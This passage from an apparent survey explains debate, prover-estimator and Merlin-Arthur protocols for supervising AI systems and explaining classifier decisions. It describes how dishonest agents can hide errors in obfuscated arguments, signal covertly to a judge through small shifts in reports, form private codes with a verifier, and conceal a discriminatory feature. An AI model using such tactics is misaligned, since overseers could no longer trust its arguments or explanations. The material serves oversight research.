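Kim and colleagues' reward, TAISCORE, is meant to credit the critic only for improvements its feedback caused. A judge reads the task, draft, critique and revision, and scores whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the proposer followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the text still fits the original task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. The program compares four critiques of each draft, so a critic gains nothing just because a draft was easy to improve.

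The best critique depends on the proposer that has to use it. When the researchers replaced a small critic with a larger one, a judge rated the critiques more highly, but the revisions hardly improved on average. Giving the same critiques to a larger proposer improved the revisions substantially. The researchers also trained three critics, each for a different proposer, and used each critic to create training data for Qwen3-8B. Data from the critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised that model's writing score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 and 2.29 for data from the critics trained for two smaller models.

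The feedback a proposer needs changes as it learns, so Kim and colleagues also alternated between training the critic and training the proposer. After three rounds, the proposer scored 76.72, compared with 75.96 when they trained each only once. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human readers preferred the text from the alternating version in 36 cases and the text from the other version in 5. The reported error margins cover repeated outputs from the same trained model, not repeated training runs, so the smaller differences between reward designs are uncertain.

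The judge, gpt-oss-120B, decided which weaknesses counted as real. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, chose the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts, so the critic is less likely to have learned only the quirks of one judge. But both judges could still favor criticism that merely sounds plausible.

For an explanation of a model's decision, a designer could replace the judge's opinion with the log-score test described earlier. The critic's reward would be how much better a predictor forecasts the auditor's rerun after reading the revised explanation instead of the original. The critic would then lose points for a false accusation that misled the predictor, even if no judge detected it.

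## Does a contest between proposer and critic make honesty the best strategy?

The case for paying the critic exactly what the proposer loses comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, with the reward going to whichever agent gave the most useful true information. Their argument that this makes honesty pay has three premises:

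- The game is zero-sum, so neither agent gains by helping the other hide a flaw.
- The judge can correctly settle the last, smallest claim in dispute.
- It is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

If all three premises hold, a false answer loses to an opponent that exposes it, so the best opening move is a true answer. Irving and colleagues call the last premise their central claim and say only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. They also hope that training can find the honest equilibrium and stay there.

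### Narrowing a claim to one check

Suppose the lender's model refused 1,024 applications last year, and someone asks how many of them it would have approved with a different postcode. The judge can rerun the model only once. The proposer answers 310, but the true number is 309.

The proposer has to say how many of the 310 fall in each half of the list. The critic picks the half with the false number, the proposer splits that half again, and so on. The judge checks only that each pair of numbers adds up.

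| Applications in dispute | Proposer's number | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,024 | 310 | 309 |
| 513 to 1,024 | 160 | 159 |
| 513 to 768 | 83 | 82 |
| … | … | … |
| 700 | 1 | 0 |

If a total is false and its two parts add up to it, at least one part must be false. A critic that knows the true numbers can therefore pick a false part at every split. After ten splits, only application 700 is left. The judge reruns it with a different postcode, the model refuses again, and the proposer loses. If the proposer had answered 309, it could have met every challenge truthfully. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below an enormous limit, with a judge who only adds, subtracts and tests one number.

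Debates in ordinary language are less tidy. In another example, one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might change sides after every statement, so the debate continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

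### What a limited judge can settle

To measure how much debate adds, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a single agent shows this program a solution, the program can settle any problem whose solutions are easy to check. If two agents debate in front of it, playing perfectly over polynomially many turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

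The proof relies on the fact that every PSPACE problem can be restated as the question of whether the first player in a game can win however the opponent replies. The debaters supply the moves, and the judge checks only the final position. Irving and colleagues describe this as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all such problems.

The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the transcript the judge needs to read. In their main technique, cross-examination, the proposer writes the result of every step of a computation, and the critic names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the critic's choice, the disputed result and the two inputs to that step. For a computation with s steps, this takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits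 for about a million steps. They prove that for every problem an efficient debate can decide, it is enough to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. These are bits in a formal transcript, so they don't convert directly into a person's reading time.

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example of the 1,024 refusals, the critic had to identify which half of the list contained the error.

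### Debates that end too soon

Even when both debaters know everything, the judge may not hear enough to reach the correct answer. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to the correct answer. They study a simple version in which each statement reveals one true fact and the judge updates its belief correctly. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. If each debater can make N statements and the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate is truth-promoting, because an honest debater can reveal every relevant fact alone.

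With fewer statements, the result can be much worse. Suppose the lender approves an applicant when exactly one of two facts is true, and each fact is independently true of half of all applicants. Knowing only one fact doesn't help the judge decide. If each debater has only one statement, the honest one reveals one fact and its opponent says something irrelevant, so the judge still sees a 50% chance that approval is correct. The best answer for both debaters is 0.5, even though both know whether the applicant qualifies. With two statements each, the honest debater can reveal both facts and win.

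This model leaves out lies about individual facts, on the assumption that an opponent could point them out and the judge could check and punish them. It therefore does not cover a judge who believes bad arguments.

### Honesty may not be the only equilibrium

Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* assumes that every bad argument has a refutation that would convince the judge, and proposes scoring each turn separately. An agent gains 1 point for convincingly refuting the previous statement and loses 2 if its opponent then refutes that refutation. It can also concede without losing any more points.

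Suppose an agent has no true objection and believes its opponent would refute a false one with probability q. The false objection has an expected payoff of 1 − 2q, so conceding is better when q is above one half. If the loss were only 1 point, as in a zero-sum version, the expected payoff would be 1 − q, and the agent would lose nothing by lying even if certain to be caught.

Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, but there may be others, because true statements may also have false but convincing refutations. An agent that expects such refutations may do best by conceding immediately, even to a lie. In a later addition to the essay, Demski accepts the stronger objection that the judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one if a dishonest agent can always find another convincing reply. Demski also admits that the essay gives little reason to prefer its scoring rule to a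 zero-sum one. The case for honesty then depends on convincing lies being harder to find than true refutations, which is close to the central claim that Irving and colleagues started with.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests of debate with people in both roles that revealed a more specific way that claim can fail. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

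Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in practice. A dishonest debater who denies that it has prime factors can split the denial at a suitable number X, claiming that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which, here and at every later split, could factor the number.

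The opponent can only guess which part contains the error. With ten splits into two parts, as in the loan example, guessing finds a single error in one debate out of 1,024 on average. With ten splits into ten parts, the rate falls to one in ten billion. The opponent can complain that the argument must contain an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument.

A judge might learn to distrust claims about factors, and Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to be a problem in practice. They worried more about the physics questions in their tests. For every one they studied, it seemed possible to build a dishonest argument that looked like an honest one. The dishonest debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise, argues that this claim supports the answer, and repeats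 the process. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in the final claims for the honest side to win.

A debate about why a model refused a loan could go the same way. A proposer that denies that the postcode mattered could claim, for each of 10,000 parts of the network, that it carried no information about the postcode into the decision. If both agents had seen the model approve the loan when rerun with a different postcode, they would know that at least one claim was false, but perhaps not which. A judge who hadn't seen the rerun would have only a long list of plausible claims.

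One solution is to require the proposer to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, so that nothing stays hidden. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Probabilities instead of a search

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the critic a task that it can do without finding the error. The proposer, which they call the prover, still splits its claim into smaller ones. The critic becomes an estimator, which only states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then has to say which probability is wrong, and in which direction. (The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint.)

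ρ measures how fragile an argument is, as explained below, and r = 1/ρ. The prover splits the claim d times, and the estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. A program draws yes or no with that probability, and the prover receives r^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.
2. Call the estimator's probability for the current claim p. The prover sets s to 1 if it says p is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. It then offers q smaller claims, which together determine whether the current claim is true.
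3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the smaller claims. The program draws one combination and works out whether it makes the current claim true (m = 1) or false (m = 0). The prover receives rᵏ·s·(m − p), where k starts at d and falls by 1 with each split.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, which becomes the current claim. The estimator has already given its probability, so steps 2 and 3 repeat.
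5. After the last split, a person judges the remaining claim as true (h = 1) or false (h = 0), and the prover receives s·(h − p).

The reward in step 3 checks whether the estimator contradicts itself. Suppose a refusal is right if the applicant failed at least two of three affordability tests, and this applicant failed all three. The prover truthfully says that the refusal was right. There is one split and ρ is 2, so the three stages are worth up to 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The table shows the prover's expected reward against an honest estimator, and against one that gives a probability of only 0.6 that the refusal was right and then an independent probability of 0.8 that the applicant failed each test.

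| Stage | Honest estimator | Dishonest estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Consistency check | 0 | ½ × (0.896 − 0.6) = 0.148 |
| Human check | 0 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Prover's total | 0.25 | 0.498 |

The dishonest estimator saves 0.1 on the opening answer but loses 0.348 later. It could pass the consistency check by giving lower probabilities for the three tests, but then it would lose more when the person checks one of them.

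Suppose the prover lies and hides the error. It claims that a statement is true because ten smaller claims are all true, when in fact one is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives the statement a probability of 0 and assigns probability 1 to exactly one of the ten claims being false, with each equally likely. Each claim on its own then has a probability of 0.9, but the probability that all ten are true is 0, so the estimator's probabilities are consistent.

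The prover earns nothing for its opening answer and nothing from the consistency check. Its only remaining way to earn a reward is to choose one of the ten claims and say that 0.9 is too low. Nine times out of ten it gains 0.1, and one time in ten it picks the false claim and loses 0.9, so its expected reward is 0. It would have earned 0.25 by admitting that the statement was false, so lying leaves it worse off even though the estimator hasn't found the error.

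### Why fragile arguments fail

The estimator could also say that one of the ten claims is false when all of them are true. The prover again gains nothing until the human check, where it gains 0.1. That is less than the 0.25 it would receive from an honest estimator, so the estimator now gains by lying. If each claim depends on ten more, through five levels, the honest prover gains only 0.00001.

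Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. Suppose each smaller claim is misjudged with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. The argument is ρ-stable if the resulting chance of misjudging the larger claim is never more than ρε. A claim that needs all ten smaller claims to be true has ρ = 10, because the ten error probabilities can add up. In their example of a more robust argument, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be misjudged to overturn the claim, so ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

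The main theorem makes two promises:

- If the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus an error η that the designer can choose. This holds even if the arguments are unstable and nobody can answer the smaller claims.

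A second theorem uses these promises to derive a result about Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. If the prover commits first, and its answers and arguments meet the conditions on nearly all questions, then in every such equilibrium it correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions.

To guarantee 95% accuracy with five splits and ρ = 2, each condition can fail on at most about one question in 6,400. With three smaller claims per split, the formula for the estimator's size gives about 1.6 trillion operations per bit of the question, before any constant factor, and each operation may consult the prover. This is an upper limit, so a much smaller estimator might be enough.

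The proof also doesn't provide a way to train the estimator. It starts with equal probabilities for every combination and repeatedly corrects any error that the prover could detect. The number of corrections is limited, so a fairly small estimator must exist. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has.

### Rejecting fragile arguments outright

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee with a simpler protocol. The proposer splits its claim into smaller ones and says whether each is true. The critic calculates ρ for that argument, and the proposer loses immediately if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise the critic chooses a smaller claim at random, with a higher chance for claims that matter more to the outcome, and the process repeats. A person judges the final claim.

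Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and that a majority is enough to establish it. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support it. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random therefore has about a one in four chance of picking a paper that doesn't support the claim, even if it can't evaluate any of the papers. If the proposer had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, a single error would have overturned the majority, so the critic could have rejected the argument as too fragile.

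An honest proposer with a suitable argument wins every debate. With d splits, a debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and four splits, this is 1 in 256, so about 770 debates give a 95% chance of catching the false answer. With 99 claims per split, the full argument would contain 96 million claims.

This guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate is reliable only on average. Li and colleagues also show that honesty is a dominant strategy, so neither side needs to predict what the other will do. A dominant strategy should therefore be easier to train for than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

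They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions, not inspect how they reach their judgments. In the example with four splits, any such method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 230 human judgments. The protocol is called instance-optimal because this limit applies to each individual problem, not just to the hardest ones.

However, many good arguments are fragile. A mathematical proof fails if a single step is wrong, and so does a causal account such as "the model read the postcode, converted it into a risk score, compared that score with a limit and therefore refused the loan". That account has four necessary steps, so ρ is 4, but a detailed account with 200 necessary steps would have ρ = 200. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims, but nobody has an equivalent for long causal accounts of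 a neural network.

### Can models learn to play honestly?

An honest winning strategy is useful only if training can find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know in advance how the judge decides and must learn from its verdicts. It finds problems that opposing debaters can never learn to solve, although cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The judge's errors can also multiply. For any constant D above 1, there are problems where the best cooperating debaters make D mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to D times k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is normally shown the correct answer, k wrong labels eventually cause only slightly more than k mistakes.

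In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, played the prover and the estimator. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge.

The estimator trained on the Brier score instead of the protocol's zero-sum reward, with the larger models' verdicts treated as the truth. It updated in every iteration. The prover trained with reinforcement learning and updated once every five iterations, so it updated only about 20 times in a run of 100.

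Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward stayed near zero or below, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. This suggests that the prover had barely begun to learn any strategy, honest or dishonest, although Guan and Hou describe agents that collapse into uninformative play or exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

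Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one ran for only 120 iterations, which took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims were barely relevant to the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou's experiment can't establish their claim that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. The theorem guarantees a reward to a prover that can split a claim sensibly and answer every part, and these models could do neither. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments. The results do show that a weak model doesn't learn these skills from the protocol's rewards, so a developer would have to start with models that already have them. Kenton and colleagues used a much stronger model and a simpler form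 of debate, and found that the proposer became more accurate.

### A right answer with any winning argument

All these guarantees concern the answer to the question under debate. If the question is only whether a refusal was right, the proposer can win without mentioning that a postcode caused the refusal.

If the debate is about the cause and the auditor's rerun settles the last claim, honest play gives a correct answer about the cause. But it doesn't guarantee that the debater's argument describes how the debater reached that answer. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from its own reasoning, because the judge wouldn't accept the shortcuts and intuitions the debater relied on.

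A debater with several winning arguments can also choose among them to serve another purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a debate in which one agent reports a probability for each step of a computation, and the judge tolerates small errors. The agent can shift every report slightly in a direction of its choice and still win. Each shift reveals very little, but over many rounds the agent can use them to tell the judge a good deal about an unrelated matter it wants to influence. Holland and colleagues add a check for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this strategy but doesn't rule out others. In the loan case, a debater could win with only true statements about income and debts, chosen so that the judge never thinks to ask about the postcode.

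## What can competing agents prove about a classifier's decision?

Some researchers restrict a debater's rationale to a piece of the input, such as a few pixels of an image or one field of a loan application. A program copies that piece from the input, so the debater can't invent it as it could a written reason. The debater can still mislead by choosing what to show, but the rationale is simple enough for exact guarantees. Most of this work trains a new classifier that can show its reasons, rather than explaining an existing one such as the lender's model.

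### Debating one pixel at a time

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested their debate proposal on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two agents saw an image that the judge couldn't see. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge was a small neural network trained on randomly chosen pixels and then frozen.

| What the judge saw | Correct with 4 pixels | Correct with 6 pixels |
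|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate in which the liar didn't have to name a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate in which the liar named a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

In the last row, the liar had a separate debate for each of the nine wrong digits and won if it fooled the judge in any of them. Naming the digit first still hurt the liar badly, because it could no longer change its claim to suit the pixels already revealed. But the judge also had only two digits to compare, which is easier than choosing among ten.

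The lying agent did best when it claimed that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The agents could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest agent couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

Both agents chose their pixels by searching through possible moves, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore shows what strong play achieves, but not whether agents would learn to play that way. It also tests only whether an answer is right, since the pixels are evidence about the digit and not about why another classifier recognised it.

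### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, designed a game that makes the revealed evidence part of the classifier itself. The names come from interactive proofs, a topic in complexity theory in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier. The game has three programs:

- Merlin sees the whole input and picks a feature, meaning a small part of the input and its contents, that should lead Arthur to the right class.
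- Morgana also sees the whole input, but picks a feature that should lead Arthur to the wrong class.
- Arthur sees one feature without knowing who sent it. Arthur then names one of two classes or declines to answer.

In a lending version, the classes could be "will repay" and "will default", and the feature could be one field of the application. Morgana takes part only in training and testing. For a new applicant, Merlin picks a field and Arthur decides.

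Two error rates measure how well the game has gone. The completeness error, ε_c, is the share of inputs for which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, including those where Arthur declines to answer. The soundness error, ε_s, is the share for which Morgana gets a wrong answer from Arthur, not counting those where he declines. Each rate is reported for the class where it is highest.

The feature causally explains Arthur's answer because Arthur saw nothing else, but it doesn't explain why Merlin picked that feature. Whether it is a good justification depends on how strongly it indicates the true class, which Wäldchen and colleagues' theorem covers.

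### The private code

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could succeed using uninformative features. Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show a patch of sea for each boat and a patch of sky for each island. Sea and sky are equally common in both classes, but Arthur would always answer correctly because Merlin's choice of patch would tell him the class.

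Morgana can break this code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur can't tell who sent it, so he can avoid such mistakes only by declining whenever he is shown sea or sky. Merlin then has to find something that appears in only one class, such as a sail.

Wäldchen and colleagues trained Merlin and Arthur on five MNIST digits. Without Morgana, the two used a code, and Arthur made few errors even with very small features that revealed little about the digit. Adding Morgana to the training eliminated the code, and Arthur then made more errors when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

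### How informative must the feature be?

The theorem concerns Merlin's average precision. Merlin picks a feature from each input, and the precision for that input is the share of all inputs containing the feature that belong to the same class as the original. The average precision is the mean of these shares over all inputs. If the two classes are equally common, an average precision of 0.5 means that the features predict the class no better than a coin toss.

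The guarantee is

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one. κ measures how unevenly features cluster in the two classes, and α compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's. In the simplest case, all three equal 1.

Suppose both error rates are 5%. At least 95% of defaulters must then have a feature that Merlin uses to convince Arthur that an applicant will default, because Merlin fails on at most 5% of them. If someone who repays also has one of these features, Morgana can show it and Arthur will wrongly predict a default, so at most 5% of those who repay can have one. With equally large classes, at least 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05), or 95%, of the people with such a feature are defaulters. Subtracting another 5% for the inputs on which Merlin fails leaves a guaranteed precision of 0.90.

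The precision also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the features and the true class. For equally common classes, the bound is 1 − H bits of the one bit needed to determine the class, where H is the entropy of the precision.

| Both error rates | Guaranteed precision if κ/α = 1 | Information in bits | Guaranteed precision if κ/α = 6 | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
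| 10% | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Unlike the guarantees for debate, this guarantee doesn't require the agents to have reached an equilibrium, so a designer can stop training at any point and measure the error rates. With 1,000 test cases in each class, the designer has to add 4.7 percentage points to each measured rate to be 95% sure that the true rates are no higher. Measured rates of 5% then guarantee a precision of only 0.81 in the simplest case.

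### When features are informative only as a group

By the argument above, Merlin's features together indicate the class, but possibly none does alone. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 pictures. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show a single fruit, and one picture of all six fish.

Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two crowded pictures, so both error rates are 1/7. Yet each fish appears in exactly one picture of each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries no information about the class.

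The quantity κ, which the paper calls asymmetric feature correlation, accounts for this. For a group of features F and a member z, the ratio to calculate is

(share of the wrong-class inputs containing any member of F that contain z) / (the same share for the right class).

Among the pictures with any fish, a given fish appears in all of those in the wrong class and one in six of those in the right class, so the ratio is 6. For each group and class, the highest ratio among each right-class input's features is averaged over those inputs, and κ is the largest of these averages. Here κ is 6 and the guaranteed precision is 0.36, correctly below the true precision of 0.5.

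α matters because Morgana may miss features that would fool Arthur. Consider the wrong-class inputs that contain one of Merlin's successful features. α is the share on which Morgana fools Arthur, divided by Merlin's success rate on the right-class inputs that contain such a feature. It can be tiny even if the two use the same search method. For example, Merlin might show the only five inked pixels in an image, whose values add up to a number that Arthur recognises. To copy this trick, Morgana might have to find five pixels with the same total among hundreds, which can be computationally very hard.

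Measuring κ or α on realistic data is usually impossible. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that both are moderate and suspect that Merlin would rarely find a way to exploit a large κ.

For small inputs, a program can play Morgana perfectly by trying every feature. For instance, an application with 14 fields has only 3,432 combinations of seven fields. A second theorem then applies, which does not involve κ or α. If the best possible Arthur fails on a fraction ε of inputs, Merlin's features fully determine the class within some set containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs. In the example, that set is the 12 pictures with a single fish or fruit.

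### Why debate doesn't give the same guarantee

In debate, the judge sees both sides' evidence together. Wäldchen and colleagues show that this can protect a private code. In a six-item version of their example, each input is a pair of numbers, and each number is a feature.

| Pair | Class | Merlin shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | B | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | A | 3 |
| 5 and 4 | B | 4 |
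| 5 and 6 | A | 5 |
| 1 and 6 | B | 6 |

Each number appears once in each class, so no number by itself indicates the class. Merlin shows the odd number for class A and the even number for class B. If Arthur sees two different numbers, they identify the pair and therefore the class. If Arthur sees only one, it must be Merlin's, and its parity gives the class. Arthur therefore classifies correctly whether Morgana reveals the other number, repeats Merlin's or shows nothing.

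When Arthur has to judge each number alone, Morgana can break the code by showing the 2 from the first pair. Both error rates can then be brought down to one third, but no lower. Since κ is 2, the theorem guarantees a precision of at least 1/6, while the true value is 1/2. In the debate version both error rates are zero, so the same formula would wrongly give a guaranteed precision of 1.

Arthur still gets every answer right in this debate, but a winning rationale isn't necessarily informative. Irving and colleagues froze the judge in the MNIST debate before the debates began, so it couldn't have taken part in such a code.

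### Can Merlin hide the real reason?

Wäldchen and colleagues also used US census records to simulate a biased employer. They trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show one field per person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex.

| Training | What Merlin showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No soundness requirement, no penalty | Sex | Arthur discriminated |
| No soundness requirement, moderate penalty | Education for men, working hours for women | Arthur discriminated through a code |
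| Soundness of at least 90%, moderate penalty | Sex | Arthur discriminated openly |
| Soundness of at least 90%, large penalty | Other fields | Accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance |

When soundness was high, Merlin could hide the field or help Arthur discriminate, but not both. Six popular explanation methods that score how much each field matters gave no such protection. For each method, the researchers trained a network that used sex to reach about 98% accuracy while the method gave sex little weight.

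They had removed marital status and family relationship from these records because both correlate strongly with sex. When they restored both fields, Merlin hid sex even with high soundness, and Arthur still discriminated with 71% accuracy, mostly by using the relationship field. This is consistent with the theorem, since the field does indicate sex. Similarly, Morgana wouldn't stop Merlin from showing a postcode that stands in for an applicant's ethnicity. Someone still has to decide whether the revealed feature is an acceptable reason.

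The theorem held in tests with pairs of MNIST digits, where many images share a small feature and the researchers could count how often it appeared in each class. The guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision. The two were close for large features, but the guarantee was far too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits.

### Larger images and language models

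Pixels work poorly as features in complex photographs, so *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with concepts. An existing model first scores how well an image matches each term in a fixed vocabulary, and then Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 of these scores to show Arthur. The table gives accuracy on two standard sets of photographs.

| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
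|---|---|---|
| Merlin-Arthur with pixels | 15.3% | 35.1% |
| Merlin-Arthur with concepts | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary network (ResNet-50) | 81.5% | 76.0% |

Morgana rarely fooled Arthur in either version, even when accuracy with pixels was 15.3%. High soundness alone therefore proves little, because an Arthur that always declined would be perfectly sound. The concept version also doesn't explain how the first model arrived at its scores. Turan and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation and don't calculate its bound for their classifiers.

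The guarantee also depends on the data. If every boat in the data is on water and nothing else is, water is a precise feature and Morgana can't exploit it. Turan and colleagues tested this with computer-generated scenes in which an irrelevant attribute predicted the class during training but not in the final test. On the simpler of two tasks, with no exceptions in the training data, the game didn't help. Accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 95.0% for a similar classifier trained on the same concepts without the game. With 105 exceptions added, accuracy with the game rose to 97.1%, while the other classifier's stayed about the same (94.8%). Morgana therefore apparently needs at least a few counterexamples.

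*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to language models that answer questions from a retrieved document. The language model is Arthur. Merlin hides the parts of the document that most distract Arthur from the right answer, and Morgana hides parts to provoke a wrong one. Arthur trains on the original document and both edited versions. On Morgana's version, the right answer and a refusal to answer count equally.

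Trying every combination of hidden words would take far too long, so Merlin and Morgana hide one word or sentence at a time, measure the effect on Arthur, and then hide together the ones that had the largest effects. The researchers trained three models with between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on three sets of questions. On Morgana's documents, the models' rate of wrong answers was 25 to 60 percentage points lower than before training and 2 to 50 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. On the original documents, they were as accurate as models given ordinary fine-tuning.

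These results show that the models learned to rely more on the document, but the information guarantee is weaker than it looks. Deiseroth and colleagues calculate that error rates of 10% guarantee 0.28 bits, the figure for κ/α = 1 in the earlier table, but the guarantee would be zero if κ/α were 6. A Morgana that tests words one at a time may also miss harmful combinations, which would lower α. Because Morgana can only hide text, the training doesn't cover documents that contain false statements.

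Their strongest guarantees also apply only to questions that the model answers correctly, so they don't identify the wrong answers. Parcalabescu, in a plain-language article also called *Bounding Hallucinations*, points out that if a system gets nine answers in ten right, a person still has to check all ten, because nothing marks the wrong one.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) applies ideas from interactive proofs to language models without any training. One model defends an answer, and another checks the steps and accepts or rejects it. In a formal proof system, if a false claim survives each round with probability at most one half, it survives ten rounds less than 0.1% of the time. This bound isn't guaranteed for language models, because a verifier that doesn't understand a subject may miss the same error in every round. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, accepted answers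 were barely more accurate than rejected ones.

### Rewarding decisions that agents can defend

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, used debate to train a new decision-maker for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its task was to choose among 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses, using hospital records with 44 measurements per patient. Two debaters, one for its choice and one for the choice of a baseline system, took turns revealing measurements until the judge had seen six. The decision-maker's reward was

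(1 − λ) × (reward for the patient's progress) + λ × (reward for winning the debate).

Raising λ made the treatments easier to defend before the judge but tended to worsen patients' outcomes, as estimated from past records.

The judge was a neural network trained to prefer the treatment a clinician had actually given over a random alternative. The table shows how often it did so, depending on who chose the six measurements.

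| Who chose the measurements | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 65% |
| SHAP, a standard method for ranking inputs by influence | About 70% |
| An agent arguing for the clinician's treatment | Nearly 90% |
| An agent trained without an opponent, then a hostile agent | 38% |
| An agent trained in debate, alternating with a hostile agent | About 85% |

Training against an opponent seems to have taught the agents to choose evidence that was hard to rebut. But the last two rows aren't a perfectly fair comparison, because the agent trained without an opponent had to reveal all three measurements before the hostile agent replied.

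This method rewards a justification for a decision whether or not it describes what caused the decision. The decision-maker sees all 44 measurements, while separate agents choose the six that the judge sees. The decision-maker might choose a dose because of a patient's age, and that dose might then win the debate because of the patient's blood pressure.

### Arguing about an existing classifier

To study the lender's current model, a designer could train Merlin and Arthur to predict its past decisions instead of whether applicants repaid. Merlin's features would then indicate what the lender's model tends to decide. But a field can predict a decision without causing it, and Arthur would still be a different model from the lender's.

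Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, also start from an existing classifier. They train a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first using a limited set of visual patterns for each class. One agent then argues for the classifier's first choice of class and another for its second. The agents take turns adding a pattern from their own class's set, and the researchers display each pattern as a region of the image.

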